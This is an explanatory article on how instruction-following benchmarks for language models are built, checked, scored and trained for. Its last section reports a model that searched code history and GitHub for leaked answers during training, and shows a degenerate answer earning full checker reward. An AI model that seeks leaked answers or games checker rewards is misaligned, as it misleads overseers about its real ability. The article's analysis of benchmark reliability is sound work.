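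Surge AI later built a harder benchmark, ComplexConstraints, from the daily work of people such as teachers, restaurant managers and film producers. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) reports 75 prompts with 1,559 criteria, about 21 per prompt. In one task, four members of a film crew have caught COVID, and the model must write a memo to the crew, trace contacts, rearrange the shooting schedule and write to the insurer that guarantees the film's completion. The memo must not name the sick, and the schedule must follow union rules on rest. According to Surge AI, top models score under 40 per cent.

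The number of prompts is probably small because expert time is expensive. If each prompt counts as a pass or a fail, a score of 40 per cent on 75 prompts has a margin of error of about 11 points either way, compared with 2 points for a score of 78 per cent on AdvancedIF. A test of this size can show that such work is hard for models, but it cannot reliably rank two models a few points apart.

Generating prompts with a program removes that limit. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (Purpura, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes MOSAIC, a benchmark built at the bank Capital One. Its program chooses one of four kinds of text, such as a marketing email, and one of eight products, such as a savings account. It then adds 1 to 20 constraints from a pool of 21. The program produced 765,472 prompts, and the researchers sampled 4,000 of them, balancing the constraints and their positions in the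 list.

MOSAIC's balanced prompts made it possible to measure how a constraint's position in a list affects compliance, which would be hard to see in logs. The Llama, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models followed constraints near the start of a list more reliably, while Mixtral, Gemini and Claude did better on later ones. A benchmark maker who always put the length limit last would therefore unintentionally favour some model families. Generated prompts are also easy to replace if the old ones leak. But MOSAIC has only 32 combinations of text and product, and every text is about a product or service, so its results may not apply to other kinds of writing.

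Surge AI's *AdvancedIF and Our Philosophy on Building Benchmarks* argues that a language model asked to write test questions passes on its own blind spots. This worry is reasonable when a model composes prompts freely. It applies less to MOSAIC, which joins fixed pieces of text, although its makers' blind spots remain.

### What the constraints cover

Researchers classify constraints in different ways. *DIALEVAL* (2026) uses five types (content, format, style, logical and numerical), while MOSAIC has a separate group for business and legal requirements. Most constraints in current benchmarks fit one of the five kinds below. JSON, in the second row, is a data format that stores values in named fields.

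| Kind | What it limits | Example | Usual grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | Words, letters and punctuation | Do not use the word "problem" | Program |
| Format | Layout, structure and length | Reply in JSON with a field called "response" | Program |
| Content | Information in the answer | Give a reason for every claim | Model judge |
| Style | Tone, voice and audience | Write as a friendly dragon | Model judge |
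| Conduct | What the model does or refuses to do | Call the search tool at most once | Program or model judge |

How an instruction is classified affects how it is graded. *DIALEVAL* gives the example of an instruction to include the value 42. An answer that contains "approximately 42" meets it as a content constraint but fails it as a numerical one. The benchmark's maker has to decide which reading applies, and preferably make it clear in the prompt.

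Wording constraints can be far more complex than a ban on commas. *LexInstructEval* (Ren, Liang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark whose rules follow a small formal grammar. Each rule has three parts: a procedure that locates a piece of text, a relation, and a value. For example, a rule might require the last sentence of the second paragraph to have exactly 12 words. The procedure finds the second paragraph, then its last sentence, and counts the words. The relation is "equals" and the value is 12. The grammar permits "greater than" only after a count, so a generator can't produce a meaningless rule such as one requiring the text of a sentence to be greater than 5.

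Ren and colleagues turned such rules into 1,243 English and 1,232 Chinese instructions, which a model screened and people then reviewed. OpenAI's o3 did best, with 70.2 per cent overall. It scored 76.9 per cent in Chinese and 63.5 in English, but the two sets are not translations of each other, so the English instructions may be harder. For the two models the researchers examined closely, adding a step to a procedure usually reduced accuracy more than adding another simple rule, so finding the right word in the right sentence seems to be difficult in itself.

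At the other extreme, some constraints are so easy that they barely distinguish between models. In MOSAIC, all seven models met eight of the 21 constraints at least 97 per cent of the time, including those on tone, clear purpose and avoiding contradictions. A model judge graded five of those eight, and an answer needed only half marks to pass, so the high rates may partly reflect lenient grading. The models differed much more when asked to arrange the text as lists with dashes. Llama 3.3 70B complied 99 per cent of the time, and a small DeepSeek-R1 model 7 per cent.

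### Adding constraints to one request

Suppose a landlord asks a model for a notice telling residents that plumbers will turn off the water on Tuesday from 9 am to noon. The model only needs to understand the request and include the facts. A benchmark maker can then add constraints one at a time.

| Added instruction | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Use at most 60 words | Control of length |
| Use the word "plumbers" exactly once | Control of wording |
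| Sound friendly | Style |
| If the water will be off for more than two hours, advise residents to store some | Deciding whether a condition applies, then acting on it |
| Return JSON with the fields "title" and "body", and keep the title under six words | Applying a limit to the right part of the answer |
| In a later message: call them "tenants" from now on | Making a change while keeping to everything else |

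A model can pass the fourth instruction without checking whether its condition applies. The water will be off for three hours, so the condition does apply, and a model that always adds such advice passes. The maker could write a second version in which the water returns at 10.30 and the advice is unnecessary. For that model to fail the second version, the instruction must say "only if", because a plain "if" does not forbid the advice in other cases.

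Suppose the maker also asks for exactly five sentences of at least 15 words each. These need at least 75 words, which breaks the limit of 60. A list of incompatible pairs would miss this contradiction because any two of the three constraints are compatible. For example, four sentences of 15 words fit the limit, and so do five shorter ones.

*IFHierBench* (Mao and Chen, 2026) uses two safeguards against contradictory instructions in its generated prompts. A table of incompatible pairs prevents combinations such as all capitals with all lower case. The program that generates the prompts also tracks the minimum and maximum possible number of characters, words, sentences and paragraphs, and rejects any combination whose minimum exceeds its maximum. For example, if a headline must contain "report" and "policy" and have at most 60 characters, the range is 13 to 60, because the two words and the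 space between them take up 13. The program also assumes between 3 and 40 words per sentence, so a demand for five sentences implies at least 15 words.

A maker can instead check that a prompt is solvable by having a model attempt it. In *COMPLEXIF*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) let a strong model make up to eight attempts at each task and kept the task only if at least one answer met every constraint. This removes impossible tasks, but also possible ones that are too hard for that model. AdvancedIF's filter did roughly the opposite, keeping only tasks that a model failed. Either way, the choice of model affects the test. Claude Opus 4.6 filtered the tasks in one half of Xu and colleagues' benchmark and then came first on that half. It may have deserved first place, but it had already solved every task in that half at least once.

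Constraints can also be compatible and still make a poor prompt. A skilled writer could write the landlord's notice without the letter "e", but would have to avoid "water", "Tuesday" and "residents". The notice would be hard to understand, and its readers might miss the warning.

MOSAIC reports a milder conflict between using given keywords and writing at a set level of readability. Nearly all the models were more likely to fail one when they succeeded at the other, with correlations of −0.28 for Llama 3.3 70B and −0.32 for Mixtral. Both demands are normal in marketing. Failures on this pair partly measure how well a model handles a trade-off, which is worth testing as long as the benchmark's maker does not report these failures as plain disobedience.

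### How the constraints combine

Results are easiest to interpret when the constraints are independent, because a response passes or fails each one separately. Adding constraints lowers the score predictably. In ComplexIF, the benchmark by Xu and colleagues, models met every constraint in 33.4 per cent of program-checked tasks with one constraint, 20.5 per cent with two, and 12.5 per cent with three. The success rate per constraint stayed between 33 and 40 per cent. Benchmark designers can therefore make a test harder by adding constraints, but most of the extra difficulty comes from having more chances to fail.

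A conditional constraint requires a model to decide whether the constraint applies. In *AGENTIF*, Qi, Peng and colleagues (2025) found that OpenAI's o1-mini met 59.8 per cent of plainly stated constraints but only 37.5 per cent of conditional ones. To find out why, they took the conditional constraints that four models had failed and removed the "if" part, so that the constraint always applied. More than 30 per cent of the failures then disappeared, which suggests that in those cases the models could do what was required but had misjudged whether the condition held.

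In other prompts, the constraints depend on one another. One ComplexConstraints task gives a team of six a budget of £3,000 for a new office. Each person may spend up to £500 except the boss, who has no personal cap, and desk plants don't count towards anyone's allowance. If the boss is one of the six and the other five each spend £500, only £500 remains for the boss and the plants. A model can respect every cap and still exceed the £3,000 budget, so it has to plan the purchases together. This resembles real office work, but a failure may come from weak arithmetic or planning instead of inattention to the instructions.

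Nested constraints, such as a word limit on each item of a list in one field of a JSON object, apply to one part of an answer inside another. The title limit in the landlord's notice is a simple case. IFHierBench has 600 prompts, 150 at each of four nesting depths, with 35 types of constraint. Its checkers find the relevant part of the answer and test only that part. Mao and Chen had GPT-5.4 label the nesting in 1,232 prompt templates from public software projects. The table compares the depths in those templates with the share of benchmark prompts on which two models met every constraint.

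| Levels of nesting | Real templates | GPT-5.5, per cent | Claude Opus 4.6, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 821 | 86.7 | 78.7 |
| 1 | 255 | 49.3 | 42.0 |
| 2 | 131 | 43.3 | 28.0 |
| 3 (or more, in real templates) | 25 | 35.3 | 22.7 |

The largest fall comes with the first level. The checkers may cause part of it, because when a model gets the outer structure wrong, they also fail everything inside it. After the first level, GPT-5.5 did not get worse at individual constraints, meeting 59.8 per cent of them at one level and 66.9 per cent at three. It probably kept declining on whole prompts because deeper prompts have more constraints.

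A quarter of the benchmark has three levels of nesting, compared with 2 per cent of the real templates. Equal groups at each depth are sensible for studying the effect of depth, but they make the overall score a poor guide to typical use. GPT-5.5 scored 53.7 per cent overall. Weighting its results by the depths in the real templates would give about 73 per cent, assuming depth is defined the same way in both counts.

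### Where the instructions appear

Most early benchmarks put everything in one message, which takes few resources and leaves no doubt about which instructions apply. In a conversation, however, people change their minds. A single message that asks for at most 60 words and at least 80 contradicts itself, but if the second limit comes three messages later, it most likely replaces the first.

ComplexIF tests instructions that accumulate over several messages. Xu and colleagues built it by reducing existing requests to their topics and having one model play the user and another the assistant. They placed constraints in different user messages, and the model under test writes only the final reply, which must meet all of them. One part has 1,245 tasks with one to three constraints that a program can check, in conversations of four to ten user messages. The other has 1,471 tasks with rubrics modelled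 on AdvancedIF. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest on the first part, with 48.4 per cent, and Claude Opus 4.6 on the second, with 76.5 per cent.

Conversation length made no detectable difference on the program-checked tasks, where models met a constraint from the first message as often as one from the last. GPT-5 scored lower on AdvancedIF's conversations (73.9 per cent) than on its single requests (86.9 per cent), even though the conversations had fewer criteria on average. But those conversations test more than memory for a standing rule, because users revise earlier drafts, switch topics, and mention facts that matter only later. Remembering a rule for ten messages appears easy for current models, while working out which earlier statements still matter appears harder. Much longer conversations may also strain memory, since Xu and colleagues report that accuracy on SEQUOR, a benchmark with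 50-turn conversations, fell as the conversations went on.

System prompts add instructions that the user may never see. Surge AI (2025) gives an example from AdvancedIF in which a fitness assistant must personalise its advice, put safety first, avoid medical diagnoses and use at most two emojis per reply. The user mentions a torn knee ligament, then asks for a plan to look "ripped" for a wedding in two months. A good answer has to help while taking the injury into account. Such prompts test whether a model follows its instructions when the user's wishes conflict with them, which a single message with a word limit cannot test. GPT-5 scored 72.8 per cent on this part of AdvancedIF, its lowest score on the benchmark's three parts.

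Agents, which use tools to carry out tasks, often have much longer instructions. For the benchmark AGENTIF, Qi and colleagues collected the system prompts of 50 working agents, 40 from public code and ten from industry. GPT-4o drafted user requests for each agent, and people rewrote them to resemble real use. The 707 instructions average 1,723 words and 11.9 constraints. The best model met all the constraints in 27.2 per cent of cases. The models tested date from early 2025 or before, so current ones would probably do better.

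Models had particular trouble with rules about tools. Even o1-mini, the strongest model on individual constraints, met only 43.2 per cent of the tool rules. The most common errors were using a forbidden tool and failing to use a required one. Models almost never followed instructions of more than 6,000 words completely, but longer instructions tend to contain more constraints, so length alone may not explain the failures.

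About a quarter of the AGENTIF instructions also contain what Qi and colleagues call meta constraints, or rules about other rules. One lets the model ignore all but the first of several listed constraints. A benchmark maker who checks every constraint in such a prompt would penalise a model for following the prompt correctly. Real system prompts make a test more realistic, but someone has to read each one closely to know what it requires.

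### The objection to arbitrary constraints

Surge AI argues against arbitrary constraints using a prompt in the style of IFEval that asks for a research proposal on how language changes, in at least 250 words, with no commas and no letter "c". This rules out words such as "change", "lexical" and "communication". Surge AI claims that the instructions people really give barely overlap with those a program can verify, and that developers who optimise for such tests teach models to contort their prose. The company has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells the human-written alternative.

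The claim of "almost no overlap" is too strong. Mao and Chen cite a study of developers' prompts in which more than 80 per cent of the output constraints were objectively verifiable. Surge AI's own fitness assistant must limit emojis and avoid exclamation marks, and a short program can check both. A program also graded about a fifth of the 10,003 rubric items that Xu and colleagues modelled on AdvancedIF. Ordinary chat users may give fewer checkable instructions than developers do, but the claim does not describe either group well.

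Defenders of arbitrary constraints can also reply that these test compliance separately from knowledge, since leaving out commas requires no knowledge of linguistics. Purpura and colleagues similarly point out that when a benchmark's constraints are specific to one task, a tester cannot easily tell whether a model failed to follow the instruction or failed at the task. However, they do not defend letter counts, and they criticise IFEval for constraints with little relevance to real applications. Their compromise, MOSAIC, uses constraints such as short paragraphs or a set of keywords, which are common in business writing but can be attached to many different tasks.

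Results from ComplexIF give the reply some support. Its program-checked part uses the odd constraints of IFBench, while its rubric part covers things people often want, such as a persona or a suitable scope. The two parts' rankings of 14 models had a correlation of 0.92, where 1 would mean the same order. The rankings should differ much more if the odd constraints measured nothing useful. However, the models ranged from small open ones to leading commercial ones, so general ability could produce much of the agreement. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came sixth on one part and third on the other, which would matter to someone choosing between the best models.

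Letter counts are a poor way to isolate compliance, though, because they also test a separate skill. Language models process text as tokens, most of which contain several letters, so a model may attempt the count and still get it wrong. In IFHierBench, the seven models together met 81.4 per cent of constraints on the exact number of sentences, 67.3 per cent on words, and 53.5 per cent on characters. Mao and Chen suggest that models have had less practice with characters, since IFEval has no checker for exact character length. Both explanations may be right, and both concern counting ability more than compliance. GPT-5.5 met 90.1 per cent of the character constraints, so models can largely overcome the difficulty.

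A constraint that is pointless in one task can be essential in another. An essay has no use for an exact character count, for example, but an advertisement or a database field may have a strict limit. Much of the oddness in generated benchmarks comes from pairing tasks and constraints at random. For IFHierBench, Mao and Chen had a model identify the kind of text each task called for and rule out formats unsuited to it, so a news brief could be in JSON but an email could not. The same step could match letter and character limits to tasks where someone would need them.

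## Checking the answers and computing a score

A tester checks each answer against its instructions, then combines the results into a score. GPT-4's first answers to IFEval scored 77, 79, 84 or 85 per cent, depending on how the tester counted.

### How a checker works

Here are simplified checkers for three common constraints.

```
no_commas(answer):
    return answer contains no ","

at_most_words(answer, limit):
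    words = split answer at spaces and line breaks
    return count(words) <= limit

ends_with(answer, phrase):
    return the last characters of answer equal phrase
```

The comma checker rarely causes disputes, but the word checker's result depends on what counts as a word. Splitting at spaces gives "The state-of-the-art oven costs £3.50." five words, while a program that counts every unbroken run of letters and digits finds nine. Both definitions are reasonable, so an answer close to the limit may pass one checker and fail another. Sentences are even harder to count. A program that ends a sentence at every full stop finds two in that example, because the price contains one, and would also end a sentence after "Dr." or "e.g."

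Formatting can make a checker reject an answer that most people would accept. Zhou and colleagues give the example of an email that must end with "P.S. I do like the cake". If the model puts the last words in bold, the added asterisks keep the ending from matching. An opening line such as "Sure, here it is:" can also make an answer fail a ban on commas.

These false negatives, where a checker fails a good answer, seem to be the main problem in mathematics. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on programs that grade answers, cites a checker for MATH-500 with 10.4 per cent false negatives and no false positives. Constraint checkers can also pass bad answers. One IFBench constraint requires quotations nested at least three levels deep, but a sample answer on Stanford AIMS Lab's *IFBench* page passes with none deeper than two. The checker probably mistook the apostrophes in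 words like "it's" for quotation marks.

Sometimes a prompt doesn't match its checker. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, reworded IFEval's prompts to test consistency and found a small number of faulty ones. One prompt required the symbol "#" at least four times, but the checker could count only the letters a to z. Another required the letter "o" at least six times, but the checker accepted only answers with fewer than six, so it failed every answer that followed the prompt. A third required the model to repeat a sentence containing commas without using any commas.

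The best protection is to have people check a sample of verdicts. In *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, Anand and Chattaraj (2026) collected about 500 human labels for 19 of their checkers. Eighteen checkers agreed with the labels every time, and the one that looked for at least two sources agreed 80 per cent of the time. The audit also exposed a bug in the checker for title length. But with about 26 labels per checker, a checker that agreed every time could still have an error rate of around 10 per cent.

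### Strict and loose checking

Zhou and colleagues score every answer in two ways. **Strict checking** uses the text exactly as the model wrote it. **Loose checking** also tries removing the markdown asterisks, the first line and the last line, in every combination. This gives eight versions, including the original, and a constraint counts as met if any of them passes.

Loose checking passes the email about the cake, but it also passes some bad answers. Deleting a line may bring an overlong answer under its word limit. Each constraint can also be met by a different version of the answer, so an answer may pass even though no single version meets every constraint.

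**Prompt-level accuracy** is the share of prompts on which every constraint is met, and **instruction-level accuracy** is the share of individual constraints met across all prompts. IFEval reports both measures under strict and loose checking, which gives four figures. Suppose a test has three prompts, A, B and C, with six constraints between them.

| Prompt | Constraint | What the model wrote | Strict | Loose |
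|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No commas | "Sure, here it is:" on the first line, then no commas | Fail | Pass |
| B | At least 100 words | 120 words | Pass | Pass |
| B | Use the word "refund" | Used twice | Pass | Pass |
| C | At most 50 words | 58 words, 12 of them on the last line | Fail | Pass |
| C | All lower case | No capitals | Pass | Pass |
| C | Exactly three bullet points | Two bullet points | Fail | Fail |

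Under strict checking, only B passes completely, and the model meets three of the six constraints. Under loose checking, A passes as well, and the model meets five.

| | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-level accuracy | 1/3 = 33% | 2/3 = 67% |
| Instruction-level accuracy | 3/6 = 50% | 5/6 = 83% |

The loose pass on A is defensible if a person will read the answer and ignore the greeting. If the answer goes straight into other software, the strict verdict is right. The loose pass on C's word limit is an error, since the user receives 58 words.

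In practice, the scores differ by less. GPT-4's prompt-level accuracy was 76.9 per cent under strict checking and 79.3 per cent under loose checking. Its instruction-level accuracy, which counts single constraints instead of whole prompts, was 83.6 and 85.4 per cent respectively. Under strict checking, the much weaker PaLM 2 S had an instruction-level accuracy of 55.8 per cent, nearly 13 points above its prompt-level accuracy.

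Other testers have added their own averages. *OctoBench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, calculates the share of requirements met in each task, then averages those shares. In the made-up example, the strict shares are 0, 1 and 1/3, which average 44 per cent instead of 50 because each prompt counts equally, however many constraints it contains. Inspect Evals reports a "final accuracy" that averages all four IFEval figures, which would give GPT-4 about 81 per cent. *When Thinking Fails* (2025) uses loose instruction-level accuracy, usually the highest of the four. A reader who sees only "IFEval: 84%" cannot tell which measure was used.

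### Why the number of constraints matters

If a model meets each constraint with probability p, and success on one constraint has no effect on the others, the probability of meeting all n is

P(all met) = pⁿ

With p = 0.95, the model meets all the constraints in a prompt 86 per cent of the time if there are 3, 36 per cent if there are 20, and 13 per cent if there are 40. Its instruction-level accuracy is 95 per cent in every case. To meet all 20 constraints 80 per cent of the time, it would need to meet each one about 98.9 per cent of the time. Prompt-level scores from two benchmarks are therefore hard to compare unless their prompts have similar numbers of constraints.

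The formula is only an approximation, partly because p tends to fall as constraints are added. In *When Instructions Multiply*, Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025) gave each of 216 IFEval tasks one to ten compatible constraints. They measured how often six models met each constraint on its own and multiplied these rates. For ten constraints, the result missed the true prompt-level accuracy by 34 points on average. When they instead used rates measured with all ten constraints present, the error fell to 2 points.

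Compliance with a single constraint can drop sharply when others are added. In a programming test by Harada and colleagues, Gemini 1.5 Pro kept to a limit on line length 99 per cent of the time when it was the only style rule, and 20 per cent of the time when there were five others. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate fell from 97 per cent to 2 per cent.

Some constraints also interfere with each other directly. Anand and Chattaraj tested all 231 pairs of 22 constraints. Fifteen pairs were impossible to satisfy together, such as at most 50 words and at least 150. Of the other 216, they estimate that about 12 per cent failed together significantly more often than their separate failure rates would predict. For example, the model never produced both exactly five bullet points and a section headed "Assumptions", though the two are compatible. The 12 per cent figure is uncertain, because their 95 per cent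 interval runs from 4.6 to 11.6, and they acknowledge that the count depends on the significance rule. There is better evidence that such conflicts exist, since the pattern across pairs was similar, though far from identical, in three models.

Dependence between failures can also raise prompt-level accuracy, the share of prompts on which the model follows every instruction. If a model sometimes ignores the whole request, its failures are concentrated in a few answers. It then has higher prompt-level accuracy than a model with the same instruction-level accuracy whose failures are spread over more answers.

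### Grading against a rubric

No short program can decide whether a letter sounds friendly or a schedule respects union rules. A model judge checks such criteria by reading the request and the answer alongside a rubric. A program then computes the score, either as the share of criteria met or as a pass only if all are met. *OctoBench* leaves out conditional criteria whose condition never arose, so that a model neither gains nor loses from them.

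A model judge is a poor substitute for a checker when a checker can verify the constraint. On prompts with five constraints, the checkers used by Harada and colleagues found that 57.4 per cent of answers met every constraint, compared with 81.5 per cent when GPT-4o was the judge.

*IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) measures judges more broadly, using 842 instructions with an average of 5.4 constraints each. Some instructions were single requests, and others included earlier messages or a system prompt. Sixteen models wrote the 6,011 answers. Where a checking program existed, it supplied the verdicts. Otherwise, two people judged each answer independently, and a third spot-checked their work and settled disagreements. The researchers then tested 22 judge models against these verdicts.

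The answers met about 75 per cent of the constraints, so a judge could be right most of the time by approving everything. Wen and colleagues therefore measured separately how well judges recognise met and broken constraints, using the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For broken constraints, precision is the share of the judge's "broken" verdicts that are correct, and recall is the share of truly broken constraints that the judge finds. The researchers also measured how strongly each judge's ranking of several answers correlated with the human ranking.

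| Grader | F1, met constraints | F1, broken constraints | Ranking correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.923 | 0.744 | 0.755 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.909 | 0.681 | 0.609 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.887 | 0.610 | 0.525 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.880 | 0.531 | 0.422 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.845 | 0.335 | 0.238 |

A judge that always answered yes would have a precision of about 0.75 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of roughly 0.85, slightly better than Llama 3.3 70B. High figures in the first column therefore don't show that a judge can find violations, which is where these judges are weak. Newer models probably find more, but Wen and colleagues found answers from stronger models harder to judge, so the problem also grows as the tested models improve.

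Missed violations shrink the differences between models' scores. Suppose a judge misses 30 per cent of broken constraints and never marks a met constraint as broken. A model that meets 90 per cent of its constraints scores 93, and one that meets 80 per cent scores 86, so a gap of 10 points becomes 7.

Judges ranked answers better when they graded each constraint separately than when they compared whole answers. GPT-5-mini's ranking correlation, for example, was 0.519 with separate grading and 0.456 without. Judges were better at grading numerical and format constraints than style or suitability for a situation. Programs can often check the numerical and format constraints, which leaves judges with the constraints they grade worst.

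### Human agreement and judge panels

The people in the table are not perfect either, which raises the question of how firm the correct verdicts are. Wen and colleagues report agreement between annotators as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa was 0.67 in the first round. If each annotator accepts about 75 per cent of constraints, they would agree 62 per cent of the time by chance, so a kappa of 0.67 means that they agreed on about 87 per cent of verdicts. Kappa rose to 0.87 in a later cross-check. The researchers also discarded ambiguous comparisons between answers, which left 71 per cent of the comparisons. A judge that ranks unfiltered answers will probably agree with people less often than the table suggests.

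Asking a judge several times and taking the majority verdict can make it more reliable. With five votes instead of one, GLM-4.6's ranking correlation rose from 0.422 to 0.484, but the smaller Qwen3-32B's rose only from 0.285 to 0.296. Using more than five votes brought little or no further improvement. Voting removes occasional errors, but if a judge consistently misreads a criterion, most of its votes will contain the same error.

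A panel of different models should do better if they make different mistakes. If three judges each err independently on 10 per cent of verdicts, the majority errs on only 2.8 per cent. The panel gives no benefit when all three misread the same vague criterion. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a three-judge majority for questions on medical records, with judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. One of the company's office-work tests also uses three judges, but assigns each rubric criterion to only one of them. This reduces the risk that a judge favours answers from its own model family, but it doesn't correct individual mistakes as a vote can.

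### How much of a lead is luck

Even with perfect verdicts, a score depends on which prompts happened to be in the test. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from all the questions it might have contained. If each of n prompts counts as a pass or a fail, and a model passes a share p of them, the standard error is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

IFBench has 294 prompts, so a score of 80 per cent has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/294), or about 2.3 points. The usual 95 per cent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 4.6 points, either way.

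For the difference between two models, the errors combine. If the two results were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 3.3 points, and a lead would need to exceed 6.5 points to be significant at the 5 per cent level. But both models answer the same prompts, and they tend to find the same ones hard. A paired comparison takes advantage of this by calculating the difference on each prompt first:

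SE(A − B) = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B)

Here r is the correlation between the two models' results across prompts. If r is 0.5 and both models score about 80 per cent, the standard error of the difference falls back to 2.3 points and the lead needed falls to 4.6. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the paired error is usually close to the error of a single score. The tests in that study graded answers as correct or incorrect, mostly in subjects like mathematics and programming, so the rule may not carry over exactly to instruction following.

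By this standard, a lead of one or two points on IFBench is weak evidence that one model is better than another. In the May 2026 scores that Ai2 published, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was 1.2 points ahead of GPT-5.5, which could easily be luck. The gap between those two models and Claude Opus 4.7 was at least 15 points, which is very unlikely to be luck.

The standard error of an instruction-level score needs correcting because constraints in the same prompt are checked against the same answer, so their results are not independent. Inspect Evals therefore groups constraints by prompt when it calculates the standard error. Miller found that ignoring such groups can make a score look far more precise than it is. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the corrected standard error was three times as large as the uncorrected one.

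### What repeated runs can fix

Models usually choose their words with some randomness, so a model can pass a prompt on one attempt and fail it on the next. Artificial Analysis therefore runs each of IFBench's 294 prompts five times. It grades the answers with the official code under loose checking and reports prompt-level accuracy, averaged over all prompts and runs.

Five runs produce 1,470 answers. If these were all independent, the standard error at 80 per cent would be only 1.0 point, but the five answers to one prompt share its difficulty. The variance of the score, which is the square of its standard error, has two parts:

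Var(score) = (V + W/K)/n

V is how much the model's chance of success varies between prompts, W is the average variation between repeated answers to the same prompt, and K is the number of runs. More runs reduce only the error that comes from W. Wang found that many benchmarks fit a simple statistical model of question difficulty in which V and W are equal for a single model. If they are equal, five runs would lower IFBench's standard error from 2.3 to 1.8 points, and infinitely many runs would lower it only to 1.6, so reducing it further would require more prompts.

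On IFEval, repeating prompts may help even less. Dong and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B each prompt ten times. The model's ordinary accuracy was 92.1 per cent, and it passed all ten attempts on 85.6 per cent of prompts. If it had the same 92.1 per cent chance of passing each attempt on every prompt, it would have passed all ten on only 44 per cent of prompts. Most of its failures must therefore have come from a small set of prompts that it failed repeatedly.

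Repeated runs are more useful for comparing two models, because pairing already removes much of the variation in difficulty. For models that solve about half of HumanEval's 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that an unpaired comparison of single runs can detect a difference of about 11 points. Pairing or averaging alone lowers this to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

The spread between runs is a misleading error bar by itself. If a model always gives the same answers, its runs agree, but another set of prompts could still produce a different score. Setting the model's temperature, which controls its randomness, to zero has a similar effect. A model with a 60 per cent chance of passing a prompt may then pass it every time, and one with a 40 per cent chance may fail it every time. In one of Miller's examples, this triples the variation between prompts, which repeated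 runs cannot reduce. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to make scores steadier.

Repeating the runs does not correct mistakes in the test itself. A checker that cannot count "#" fails the same prompt in every run, and a lenient judge is too lenient each time. Even a very small standard error does not account for these mistakes.

### What a published score must state

A score reported in enough detail to compare with others might read: "IFBench, single-turn, 294 prompts, official code, loose checking, prompt-level accuracy, mean of five runs: 80.0% (standard error 1.8)." The version of the prompts and checkers also matters, since Dong and colleagues repaired some of IFEval's. If a model judge did the grading, readers need to know which model was used, its instructions, and how often it agreed with people.

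The report should also list the tested model's settings, including its temperature, reasoning effort, output limit and system prompt. Dong and colleagues found that giving a model a persona in the system prompt could lower its consistency across reworded prompts by up to 8.2 per cent. Artificial Analysis documents most of these settings for IFBench, including a temperature of 0 for models that do not reason before answering and 0.6 for those that do, unless the developer recommends another. Its description of the test gives no standard error.

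A paired comparison of two models requires their results on each prompt, not just a standard error for each model. Wang recommends that benchmark maintainers publish these results, ideally with several answers per prompt, so that anyone can calculate whether one model's lead over another is larger than chance would explain.

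## How models are trained for these tests

Even when a model's lead on a benchmark is too large to be chance, it can come from training aimed at the test. A developer can raise a model's score faster than its ability to follow instructions by training on leaked test items, generating practice prompts from the benchmark's constraint types, using the benchmark's checkers as rewards, or producing many versions of the model and keeping the one that scores best.

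### Practising the benchmark's own constraint types

Leaked items probably matter less in instruction-following tests than in mathematics tests, because an IFEval prompt has many acceptable replies and no answer key to memorise. A developer can also train for a higher IFEval score without the original prompts, since the 25 constraint types are public and a short program can attach them to any number of ordinary requests.

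Some developers have openly described doing this. Pyatkin and colleagues point to the technical report on NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 340B, which describes pairing machine-written instructions with constraints from IFEval's list. The Tülu 3 researchers used the same list and also used the checkers to give rewards during training.

Reusing the checkers can also teach a model their quirks. If a checker counts "state-of-the-art" as one word, training pushes the model towards that definition, whether or not users share it.

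A model can find leaked answers during training. Liquid AI, which builds small models for phones and laptops, reports in its announcement *LFM2.5-24B-A2B* (2026) that the model searched for final answers in a code project's history and on sites such as GitHub. The company tightened the isolated environments it used for training and ran its published tests in sealed ones. This loophole matters more for coding tests than for tests of constraints such as word limits, which have no answer to look up.

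### Reinforcement learning on constraints, step by step

Pyatkin and colleagues wrote 29 new constraint types for training, a set they call IFTrain, and a checker for each. The types cover basic operations that models found hard, such as copying part of the prompt, counting and formatting. None of them appears in IFEval or among the 58 types of IFBench, which the same team kept for testing. Training repeats five steps:

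1. A program takes an instruction from a public training set and appends one or more constraints from IFTrain and IFEval. A list of conflicts rules out contradictory pairs. Most of the experiments used 60,000 to 100,000 such prompts.
2. The model writes 16 answers to the prompt, with enough randomness that they differ.
3. The checkers test every answer against every constraint.
4. A program adds up the results to give each answer a reward.
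5. An update to the model's parameters makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

The reward for an answer to a prompt with n constraints is

R = v₁m₁w₁ + v₂m₂w₂ + … + vₙmₙwₙ

where v is the checker's result for a constraint, and m and w are a multiplier and a weight that the researchers can set to make some constraints count for more. The update uses an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which compares each answer with the others written for the same prompt:

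advantage = (R − average R in the group) / standard deviation of R in the group

Suppose the prompt is "Explain why bread rises", and the answer must have at most 50 words and use "yeast" exactly twice. The table has four made-up answers instead of 16, with every multiplier and weight set to 1.

| Answer | At most 50 words | "Yeast" twice | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A clear explanation in 40 words | Pass | Pass | 2 | +0.90 |
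| "Yeast. Bread. Yeast." | Pass | Pass | 2 | +0.90 |
| A clear explanation with "yeast" three times | Pass | Fail | 1 | −0.30 |
| A clear explanation in 80 words with "yeast" four times | Fail | Fail | 0 | −1.51 |

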